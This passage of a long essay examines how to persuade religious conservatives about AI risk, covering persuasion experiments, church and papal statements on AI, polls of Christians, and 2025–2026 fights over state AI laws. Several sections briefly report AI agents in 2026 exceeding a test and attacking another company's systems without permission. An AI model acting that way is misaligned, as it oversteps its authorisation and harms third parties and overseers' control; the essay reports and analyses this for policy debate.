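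These lectures are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. A student who has just listened to a likable visitor may give the answer he thinks she wants. The lectures also combined shared faith with scientific expertise, so the change in students' answers cannot show which of the two persuaded them. And college students may be easier to persuade than their parents.

Other research on messengers is inconclusive. Kim and colleagues cite two papers that support having fellow conservatives deliver environmental messages, and two others that found no evidence that it helps. A conservative label may not be enough for a stranger to earn conservatives' trust.

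### Does tailoring a message help?

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that new information usually moves people of different politics in the same direction and by about the same amount, even when they start far apart. On this view, a campaigner should look for a good argument and use it with everybody.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, studied 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The archive was complete, so it included the failed tests that journals often leave out. Some advertisements persuaded people more than others, but common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive did little to predict which.

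Tappin and other colleagues tested microtargeting, which means choosing each person's message based on personal characteristics. According to MIT Sloan, targeting people by several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting them by one. David Rand, who worked on the study, told MIT News that "we didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." But targeting by one characteristic did have some advantage, so the result is evidence against elaborate tailoring more than against all tailoring.

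*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a 2024 study, tested messages written by the AI model GPT-4. It reports that the messages persuaded people, but that those written to fit a reader's politics and background were no more persuasive than the best message written for everyone.

However, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experiments on messages that match people's goals, needs or values, and found that matching increases persuasion, with a modest average correlation of 0.20. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a small but consistent advantage, across four studies, for political advertisements that match people's personalities, and concludes that generative AI can automate the tailoring. It estimates that such tailoring would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. This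 estimate is based on how persuasive people found the advertisements, though, and people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

Much of this disagreement arises because researchers make different comparisons. Suppose a fairness argument for shorter sentences raises support by 5 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, while a redemption argument raises it by 6 points in both parties. A researcher who tests the two arguments on Republicans will correctly report that reframing tripled the effect. Another researcher, who asks whether a campaign should send the parties different arguments, will correctly find no benefit, because redemption is the better argument for both.

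The climate megastudy found something similar. Its purity message was designed for conservatives, but it raised financial support by 6 points in the whole sample and 7 among Republicans. The message seems to have worked well for most people.

Sample size could explain some of the remaining disagreement. An experiment needs many more participants to show that liberals and conservatives respond differently than to show that a message works on average. The early experiments on moral reframing had about 300 participants each, divided among two or three messages, so each result depended on fairly few conservatives. The true effects are probably smaller than those studies suggest, and may be close to zero for some messages.

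A campaign would therefore do better to test several arguments on a large sample than to pick one that, according to the theory, should appeal to conservatives. A moral argument might well do best, and the campaign may then be able to use it with liberals too, instead of telling different audiences different things.

### What a survey experiment leaves out

Even a very good message test reproduces little of what Prison Fellowship did. A participant reads one article by a stranger and answers some questions. Prison Fellowship's volunteers visited prisons repeatedly, came to know inmates by name, and discussed what they had seen with people from their own churches. Repeated contact might change people in ways that a single article cannot. Field experiments on election campaigns have found that when early contact persuades voters, the effect fades.

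The experiments also leave out the long friendships and public commitment that led other conservatives to trust Colson and Nolan on prisons. Putting a pastor's name on an article doesn't reproduce the trust a participant would have in a pastor who had been a friend for 20 years.

Surveys measure the average effect on many ordinary people, whereas prison reform depended heavily on a few dozen politicians and activists. If a message moves the average Republican by a tenth of a point, we learn little from that about whether someone like Newt Gingrich would change his position after years of conversation with people he respects. Survey participants are also anonymous and, unlike politicians, don't risk losing a primary over their answers.

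None of this shows that the long campaign was more persuasive than the messages. The campaign had no control group, and the people who chose to visit prisoners may have been more sympathetic from the start. Researchers could test part of this with a ministry that has more interested churches than it can handle. The ministry could choose by lottery which churches visit prisons this year and which wait until next year. Comparing all members of both groups after a year would show whether the visits had changed anyone's views on sentencing.

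### AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested a religious argument about AI risk on religious conservatives. There also seems to be little good evidence on which arguments about AI risk persuade Republicans. Polls of churchgoers can show what they already think of AI, but not what would change their minds.

The environmental experiments are an uncertain guide for messages about AI. A photograph of someone drinking dirty water can easily make pollution disgusting. Losing control of a computer system is not disgusting in the same way, so a purity message about AI might have to concern something else, such as corrupting children or treating a machine as sacred. That message could make people dislike AI without making them more worried about losing control of it. Conservatives have also heard party leaders argue about climate change for decades. If their opinions on AI are less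 settled, a good message might change them more, but so might an opposing message.

A useful experiment would vary the argument and the speaker separately. Some participants would read that advanced AI threatens people who bear God's image, and others would read a secular warning about the same danger. Half of each group would see a pastor's name on the article and half a computer scientist's. Comparing the four groups would show whether the religious argument or the religious speaker mattered, which Hayhoe's lectures could not show. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, to test whether any of the articles had an effect.

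The sample would need several thousand evangelicals and conservative Catholics, many of them well to the right of center. The researchers should ask about support for a particular law as well as general worry about AI, since a person can fear AI and still oppose regulating it. They should also give participants a chance to write to their senators, and survey them again a few months later. Some participants should also read the opposing case, such as the argument that regulating AI would give the federal government more power, because conservative voters are very likely to hear it.

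## What churches have said about artificial intelligence

Churches have been publishing arguments about AI since 2019, so an experimenter would not have to invent any. Most of these arguments start from the belief that God made human beings in his image, which Colson used to defend prisoners. Churches apply this belief mainly to harms that people already suffer, such as job loss and the exploitation of children. Some of the arguments also bear on whether people will keep control of advanced AI.

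### The Southern Baptists in 2019 and 2023

The Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. More than 70 religious leaders signed it, according to Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (2026). WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* reported that specialists in business, public policy, technology and theology wrote its 12 articles, on subjects including medicine and war. *The Gospel of AI* (Thacker, 2019), by a member of the commission's staff, called it the most prominent treatment of the issue by American evangelicals.

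The statement says that nobody should attribute "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency" to technology. Joe.My.God.'s *Evangelicals Flip Out Over Medical AI*, a hostile blog post, quotes this passage and another that forbids using technology to take over the dominion God gave to humanity alone. The statement therefore says that governments should never hand their authority to an AI system, and that soldiers and commanders cannot pass moral responsibility for killing to a machine. It also says that neither governments nor companies should use AI to violate people's rights.

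An evangelical statement on artificial intelligence says believers should use AI without worshiping or fearing it. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* quotes the statement as saying "Christians must not fear the future," because God is sovereign. The statement's last article expects AI that will far surpass many human abilities, but it does not ask anyone to stop building such systems. It says nothing people create can defeat God's plan or replace humans as bearers of his image.

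Some readers complained that the theology was too narrow. The ERLC replied that this was deliberate, because the signers had not claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

In 2023 the delegates to the Southern Baptists' annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI, the first by any denomination, according to Baptist Press. In general terms, they asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with great care, and Christians to use it honestly and help shape it before it changed their churches. They did not propose a law or a limit on what companies may build. At the same meeting, the delegates cited the image of God in condemning gender transitions, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. Because that belief is used to support so many positions, a legislator cannot work out what to do about AI from it alone.

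Southern Baptists have since written mostly for ministers. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) asks them to oppose deception and keep people's trust when they use AI. *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alabama Baptists reminded believers that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

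### The Joint Statement signed in Rome

In October 2025 Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Rome, though it is unclear which one. The association calls it the Rome Call for AI Ethics, but the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life issued a document by that name with Microsoft and IBM in 2020.

Kim signed a newer text, the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) calls it a Joint Statement on AI Ethics and says the American Security Foundation convened the meeting. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists him among those who signed it on October 23, along with Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. The association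 later called it the Joint Statement too.

The Joint Statement has five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. They are addressed largely to the people who build and deploy AI, though Kim argues that believers must help make it ethical. The signers also insisted that AI remain under human control. This makes the statement more relevant to loss of control than the Southern Baptist resolution is, but people who agree that humans should control AI may still disagree about how to test whether a company controls its systems.

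Some religious leaders want a different kind of test. At the same summit, Elder Gong, a leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, repeated his call for a "Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation" of AI models, according to Mormon Newsroom. He was concerned about how the models portray faith traditions. Participants reaffirmed the five principles at a 2026 meeting in Athens that was meant to put them into practice, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*.

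The National Association of Evangelicals has also asked for state and federal rules that protect the most vulnerable people. On its policy page, it cites Genesis 1:26–27 and says that Congress's decisions will affect churches and children for years. It lists public letters there, including one from June 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation and one from February 2026 in support of survivors of AI exploitation. The association issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem*. Kim told the columnist that the technology was "raising the larger question of what does it mean to be human."

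### The pope's encyclical

On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, and it has much more authority among Catholics than a convention resolution has among Baptists, whose churches govern themselves.

The pope called for robust regulation of AI. He also warned about automated killing and the extraction of personal data, according to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). He asked ordinary people for "digital sobriety," or restraint in using technology. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) discusses the objection that this phrase treats AI as a matter of personal choice when it needs public policy. This is a fair criticism of the phrase but not of the whole encyclical, since the pope also asked for regulation.

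The Washington Stand, the Family Research Council's news site, found that the encyclical and the 2023 Southern Baptist resolution agree on three points despite their different theology: AI is not morally neutral, human dignity is not negotiable, and families have duties that no algorithm can take over. This agreement could help a campaign that needs both evangelicals and Catholics, as the campaign for prisoners' right to worship did.

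Less conservative churches are also working on AI. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit in August 2026, and the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America released a theological paper that fall to widen discussion, according to Potter's *ELCA releases paper on artificial intelligence considerations* (2026). The National Council of Churches, whose 37 denominations have about 30 million members, plans to meet in early 2027 to decide on guidance. It discussed AI in October over breakfast at a conference, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), but none of the four statements it adopted there was on AI.

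### The theological arguments

The belief that people are made in the image of God leads to two claims about AI. The first is that people have a worth that machines lack, so a chatbot cannot replace a friend. RaShan Frost, the ERLC's director of research, said in CBN News' *AI Starting to Replace Christian Community and Spirit-Led Sermon Prep* that a person who connects with a machine connects with "something that is not created in His image." He linked such false intimacy to suicide and hatred of other groups.

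The second claim comes from the same verses of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the earth. If God entrusted that dominion to people alone, they have no right to give it to a machine, even one that would govern well. This claim is more useful to someone worried about losing control of AI, because it would apply even if a superintelligence made everyone rich and healthy.

The pope wrote that AI systems, unlike people, have no body and feel no joy or pain, "nor do they have a moral conscience," as quoted in The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself*. A system can attack a computer network without a conscience or feelings. If the pope is right that AI has neither, people have all the more reason to supervise it closely.

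Idolatry means giving a created thing the trust or worship owed to God. The 2019 statement calls AI unworthy of "man's hope, worship, or love." A Christian could use this argument against a company that promises superintelligence will solve every human problem, but also against people who warn about superintelligence, since treating a machine as unstoppable credits it with something like divine power. In October 2026 Swiss church leaders rejected stories of both "salvation" and "doom" through AI, according to The Pillar's *Concern for humanity, relationships drives Swiss religious leaders’ AI guidelines*. A briefing from the Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical network, likewise called AI "neither savior nor threat in itself," according to Christian Today's *Evangelicals consider AI’s role in the Great Commission*.

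The pope compared the present to the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people build a tower to reach the heavens and make themselves secure, and God confuses their language so they cannot finish it. The pope saw the same temptation in "building a future that excludes God." He objects to the builders' motives, so his argument could apply to a superintelligence before it had hurt anyone. But God himself stops the tower, so a believer might expect him to stop AI too. Mike Jackson, a British Baptist minister, finds the story hopeful because it reminds readers that God's plans for humanity continue.

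Catholic teaching on the dignity of work addressed technology as early as 1981, when an encyclical by John Paul II described it as an ally of work that becomes an enemy when it replaces workers or takes away their responsibility. By that standard, a factory could wrong its employees without laying anyone off, for example by leaving them nothing to do except obey a program. The 2019 statement adds that a person's worth does not depend on economic contribution. That is some comfort to someone who has lost a job to a machine, but it also makes the loss seem slightly less serious.

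Nearly all these texts hold that people cannot hand moral responsibility to a machine. The Blaze explains that when an employer uses AI to sort job applications, a manager can be accountable for the decisions only if they can see the reasons and correct the result. If the system rejects a qualified applicant and the manager can't explain why, putting the manager's name on the decision does not make anyone accountable.

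This standard would be very demanding if anyone applied it to AI agents, which can take thousands of steps faster than a person can read them. A company that could not explain or correct its agents' actions would fail it, whatever those actions were. The churches have mostly applied the standard to hiring, medicine and weapons, but it is probably their best argument for limits on systems that nobody understands.

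The Swiss leaders wrote in their guidelines that the deepest danger was people "voluntarily surrendering their freedom and responsibility." They had used AI to research and edit the guidelines, and The Pillar ran the text through software that flagged heavy use of AI. A spokeswoman for the bishops replied that people had remained fully responsible for the final version.

### Superintelligence and the end times

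Several of these texts can support a case for limiting superintelligence, but not on their own. The Joint Statement's demand for human control rules out a system that nobody could control, and the 2019 statement's argument about dominion rules out letting such a system govern. A company that expects to stay in control could accept both and keep building. Someone who wants the company to stop must also show that this expectation is unreasonable, which is a technical question on which churches have no special knowledge. Some religious leaders have gone further as individuals by signing open letters against superintelligence.

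Beliefs about the end of the world can also affect how Christians respond to AI. Many evangelicals expect the rapture, when Christ will take believers out of the world before a time of great suffering. Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, had been getting questions about AI from his congregation of about 150. He told them that "AI wants to be God" and connected AI surveillance with the Book of Revelation. He told the Mint columnist that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

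Despite his alarm about AI, Hutchinson hopes it will cure diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that the United States should not slow down and let China get ahead. He says what he sees coming "doesn't scare me," though it bothers him for people who are not ready. His alarm leads him to call for repentance. If the disaster is part of prophecy, a law may seem unable to prevent it.

The Southern Baptists' 2023 resolution asks Christians to approach AI with hope about how God will complete history, and to avoid both uncritical acceptance and fearful rejection. This hope could give a person the courage to oppose a powerful industry, but it could also persuade him that God will not allow human extinction, so he need not worry about preventing it. Christians who believe that God controls history have usually still guarded against other dangers, for example by locking their doors. A campaigner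 could make this comparison without asking anyone to change his beliefs about the end times.

### The Catholic bishops' task force

The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops was already asking for AI laws before the encyclical. Its *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* announced a letter to Congress dated June 9, 2025. In the letter, the bishops asked for human oversight of weapons and employment decisions, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI. They also warned about the water and electricity that data centers use.

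On September 3, 2026, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) published ten steps for keeping AI "at the service of humanity," according to Catholic Culture's *USCCB publishes brief text on AI*. The steps include protecting privacy, promoting the dignity of work and making sure that human beings are responsible for decisions. The conference also calls for international cooperation, which any agreement to limit superintelligence would need.

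Less than two weeks later, the conference's Administrative Committee met with people from the industry and unanimously approved a task force on human dignity and AI. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley, chairs it. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for "meaningful safety guardrails" and online protection for children, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*.

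The bishops' language had become more urgent. Chieko Noguchi, the conference's spokeswoman, referred to "real and present dangers" and said that recent events had made the need for action clearer. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four days before the meeting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower progress. The bishops were asking a Republican Congress to act, although Trump had called the alarm over AI a "hoax" two days before the meeting.

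The US Catholic bishops' AI task force plans to lobby for laws, teach dioceses how AI works, keep talking to developers and report to the Vatican's AI commission. At the bishops' November meeting, Cantú added that it would monitor the effects on jobs and speak up for workers. The bishops also voted not to invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, according to WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*. Other Catholic institutions use the same investment guidelines, so the rule could cost a company money, though its effect will depend on what the bishops count as failing to safeguard dignity.

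Archbishop Paul Coakley, the conference's president, told reporters that AI was a faint reflection of human intelligence and that "it's ours to guide and correct." Researchers who worry about superintelligence would agree that people have this duty, but they doubt that people will still be able to carry it out.

### The companies and the clergy

AI companies have been seeking out religious leaders as they debate how to make their models behave morally. The Vatican invited a co-founder of Anthropic to speak at the presentation of the encyclical (Mind Matters, 2026). At the September meeting in Washington, about seven experts from four companies spent two and a half hours with roughly 30 bishops. The participants agreed not to disclose who said what.

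The meetings gave bishops a chance to learn about AI and let the experts speak more frankly than they could in public. In a video quoted by WFTV, Cantú admitted that bishops know little about technology but said "we're learning quickly." However, bishops who learn about AI from the companies they want to regulate may also pick up the companies' view of what is practical, and outsiders cannot check what was said. Prison ministries had a similar difficulty with wardens, who could shut them out.

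The suspicion grew in October 2026, after the New York Times reported that Anthropic had tried and failed to change the Vatican's position on whether AI could be conscious. If the report is right, the company was asking the church to reconsider one of its main reasons for separating people from machines. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said he was uncomfortable with people who "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models," and called it a real safety issue. His point is reasonable, but he has a competitive interest in making it.

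Some Christians also distrust AI companies' warnings. Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science, a British organization, said in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* that he was cynical about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. According to Mint, some believers consider executives arrogant for expecting to get rich from a technology they describe as safe only in their own hands. A religious campaign on AI risk would probably be more credible if it took no money from these companies and relied on independent experts.

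### What pastors and churchgoers think

Most polls of American Christians about AI have asked about its role in church. Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptists' publishing house, surveyed 1,003 Protestant pastors and 1,200 churchgoers in September 2025. Sixty-one percent of the churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, as were 67 percent of those with evangelical beliefs, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds*. Ten percent of the pastors used AI regularly, and 32 percent were experimenting with it. The pastors' most common worry, shared by 84 percent, was that AI would produce errors.

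Lifeway also asked churchgoers whether they would value a sermon that applied biblical principles to AI. 42 percent said yes and 43 percent said no. About half of those under 50 wanted one, but only a third of those 65 and older did. Pastors who preach about AI risk may therefore meet some resistance from older members.

The polling firm Barna surveyed just over 1,500 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. The table gives the share of pastors and of practicing Christians who felt positive about each use of AI, as reported in Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*.

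| Use of AI | Pastors | Practicing Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Creating church programs | 64% | 73% |
| Interpreting Scripture | 29% | 58% |
| Writing sermons | 27% | 58% |
| Spiritual counseling | 10% | 47% |

Pastors are much more cautious than their congregations about AI in the work that pastors consider their own. Yet 83 percent of practicing Christians also told Barna they were concerned about how AI interprets Scripture, according to The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026). Many people must therefore feel both positive and concerned about the same thing, so a high level of "concern" in a poll doesn't mean people want something stopped. Barna did this research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and has an interest in how they use AI.

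A survey of 1,039 evangelicals by Grey Matter Research and Infinity Concepts comes closer to AI risk. About seven in ten called AI dangerous, and the same share said it made them concerned about the future. Only 25 percent viewed AI positively and 38 percent viewed it negatively, although Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* presents the results as optimism. Some respondents may have called AI dangerous because it spreads lies or takes jobs, so we cannot tell from this answer how many evangelicals fear losing control of it or would support a law to prevent that.

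The Lifeway and Barna surveys also came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

### Present harms and the risk of losing control

Some critics think the churches are right to concentrate on present harms. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, accuses policymakers of "obsessing over science fiction" while damage accumulates. It says organizations aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have put billions of dollars into preventing a hypothetical rogue superintelligence. It cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the scholar Émile P. Torres, who argue that this leaves practical policy neglected.

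There are good reasons to begin with existing harms. Churches know people who have lost jobs and parents whose children have come to depend on chatbots, much as Prison Fellowship's volunteers knew prisoners. Legislators can also check whether a law has reduced such harms and change it if it has not, whereas nobody can measure in this way whether a law has made extinction less likely.

The incidents of 2026 weaken the part of the argument that treats loss of control as science fiction, though Merrifield may still be right about the companies' motives. In July AI agents went beyond a test and attacked another company's systems without permission. Amodei admitted it was easy to dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But he argued that a more capable swarm whose goals matched human values as poorly "could have caused catastrophic damage."

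John Wyatt, a British Christian scientist, thinks the prospect of human extinction "seems overblown," but he has little doubt that more powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. David Watts, a biophysicist, doubts that superintelligence is inevitable and points out that humanity survived for millennia without electricity. But there were far fewer people then, and they did not depend on electric pumps for water or on computers to distribute food.

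Wyatt's position gives churches a reason to care about control of AI even if they haven't settled the argument over extinction. Some of the rules they already want would help with both present harms and loss of control, but others would not. A rule requiring companies to show that a person can understand and correct their systems would protect job applicants today and make it harder to release agents that nobody can supervise. A law that keeps children away from sexual chatbots is worth having, but it would not require anyone to test whether an agent will stay within the limits its operators set.

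## Religious conservatives' campaigns on AI law, 2025 and 2026

Most church statements on AI are addressed to everyone, which makes them easy for a politician to ignore. In May 2025, two evangelical ministers with ties to President Trump instead wrote to him directly. Samuel Rodriguez, the president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Johnnie Moore, who founded a public relations firm and later signed the Joint Statement in Rome, had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. In *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo called their letter a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups.

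### The letter to Trump

The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Moore and Rodriguez begin the letter by calling Trump "the AI President" and saying that divine providence has made him the world's leader on AI. They believe God has positioned him for "such a time as this." That phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which a queen risks her life to ask the king to spare her people from slaughter. It is flattering, but Christians who know the story would also take it to mean that a person in Trump's position has a duty to prevent a disaster.

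The ministers then assure him that they are not against technology. They say they are pro-science, favor economic growth, and want the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly. They write about competition with other countries: "There is no alternative. We must win."

Their central demand is that the country build AI quickly for medicine and other practical uses but refuse to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." This explicit objection to uncontrolled superintelligence goes further than the Southern Baptist resolution of 2023.

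Winning the AI race and refusing to build an autonomous superintelligence are compatible aims if the race is for useful tools. A country could lead the world in medical AI, for example, without building a superintelligence. But the largest companies are trying to build AI that can do any task better than a human expert, which makes the two aims hard to reconcile. If China seemed close to building such a system, Trump would have to choose between winning and refusing to build a machine that nobody could control, and the letter does not address that choice.

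The ministers asked for much less than their warning might justify. They suggested that Trump convene an advisory council, or direct an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The council would include religious people, ethicists and others without a commercial motive. They did not ask for a law, mandatory tests or a limit on what companies may build.

In an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore said the council should be nonpartisan and independent of lobbyists. He called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist." He listed uncontrollable machines among the dangers but also worried about repeating the history of nuclear power, which he said the United States had halted for 30 years because of "bad, paranoid policy."

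The signers included Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, who leads an association of Christian counselors. Other people could apply online to add their names. The published list has only about 30 names, compared with thousands on Prison Fellowship's Justice Declaration. It includes several people from Rodriguez's own organization, a retired English vicar and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father." Moore and Rodriguez could not claim the backing of many Christians, so the letter's influence depended on their own standing.

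Trump does not appear to have set up the council. Perrigo noted that many of Trump's AI advisers dismissed the danger of losing control of AI, and that David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, had warned that regulation would threaten the country's position against China. Over the next year, the administration worked to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

### The fight over state laws

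Preemption means federal law or policy blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. It became the main dispute in AI law because Congress had passed no general law on AI, while state legislatures were passing many AI laws. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

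In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. The National Association of Evangelicals urged congressional leaders to reject it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a large budget bill.

The association objected because it wanted states to be able to respond to new problems. Its other requests concerned sexual deepfakes, children's safety online and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The objection had little to do with superintelligence, but the association's leaders had at least heard the argument that people could lose control of AI, because the association recorded a podcast with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

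Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. In November, 43 faith leaders sent Congress a letter asking it to leave state laws alone (Chow 2025, *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit focused on AI safety, published the letter on its website. Congress did not pass a ban, so on December 11 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

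| Date | Federal action | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Has the Justice Department challenge state laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for one "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft bill in the House | Blocks state laws for three years |
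| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Treats a state law as void where it conflicts with federal regulation |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House | Bars new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Lets stricter state laws stand |

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would put independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for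 emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead with her revision without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her revision would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. She has released a summary but not the full text.

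There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but small ones may have to leave some states. A strong federal law would also protect people in states that have passed nothing. Trahan's approach would keep the benefit of a national minimum, although someone would still have to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one.

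### How much the religious groups contributed

No single group can take credit for a vote of 99 to 1. Governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had also opposed the ten-year ban. Governors had reason to oppose it whatever they thought of AI, because it would have reduced their power. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, attacked the ban from the right. Some senators presumably joined the winning side once they saw the ban would fail. The evangelical association's letter may have helped, but the Senate could easily have voted the same way without it.

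Religious leaders were probably most useful with Republicans who needed a conservative reason to oppose the White House. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith," and that faith leaders therefore influence them. MacKenzie's organization works with these leaders, so he has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, since white evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters.

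More specific evidence comes from the Faith Family Technology network, a small group run by Michael Toscano, a Catholic at the Institute for Family Studies, and Brad Littlejohn. Its members, who include public policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders, meet every week. They wrote and circulated letters against preemption and talked privately with Bannon's team. Chow reports that they also shaped the final text of a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Helping to write a bill is more direct influence than signing a letter, though much of this account seems to come from the network's own leaders.

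The later resistance to preemption came largely from state officials. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House told a Utah senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. A Republican could evidently oppose the White House on AI safety and still win a primary, though the result does not show that voters chose Fiefia because of AI.

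Other opponents turned to the courts and federal agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC, a secular privacy group, challenged each of the administration's moves. But Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. So the administration could get states to weaken their AI laws without an act of Congress.

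Religious groups have pressed Congress hardest on harm to children. The National Association of Evangelicals joined a coalition that asked the House to restrain chatbots. The Catholic bishops who visited Congress in September 2026 asked for safeguards such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The House had passed a version without the Senate bill's "duty of care," and the Senate adjourned for the elections without resolving the difference, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo calls for AI safeguards*. Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026) reported in April that faith leaders had also asked for limits on AI weapons.

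### Geoffrey Miller's speech to the national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wants to stop superintelligence altogether. In September 2025 he made his case at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered participants. The speakers included cabinet officials and senators, and many attendees worked in the administration. By Miller's account, most of them were Christians.

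Miller said that superintelligence could exterminate humanity, and he put the probability well above 50 percent. But he had noticed that many people find this too speculative or distant to worry about, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived and the AI companies got what they wanted.

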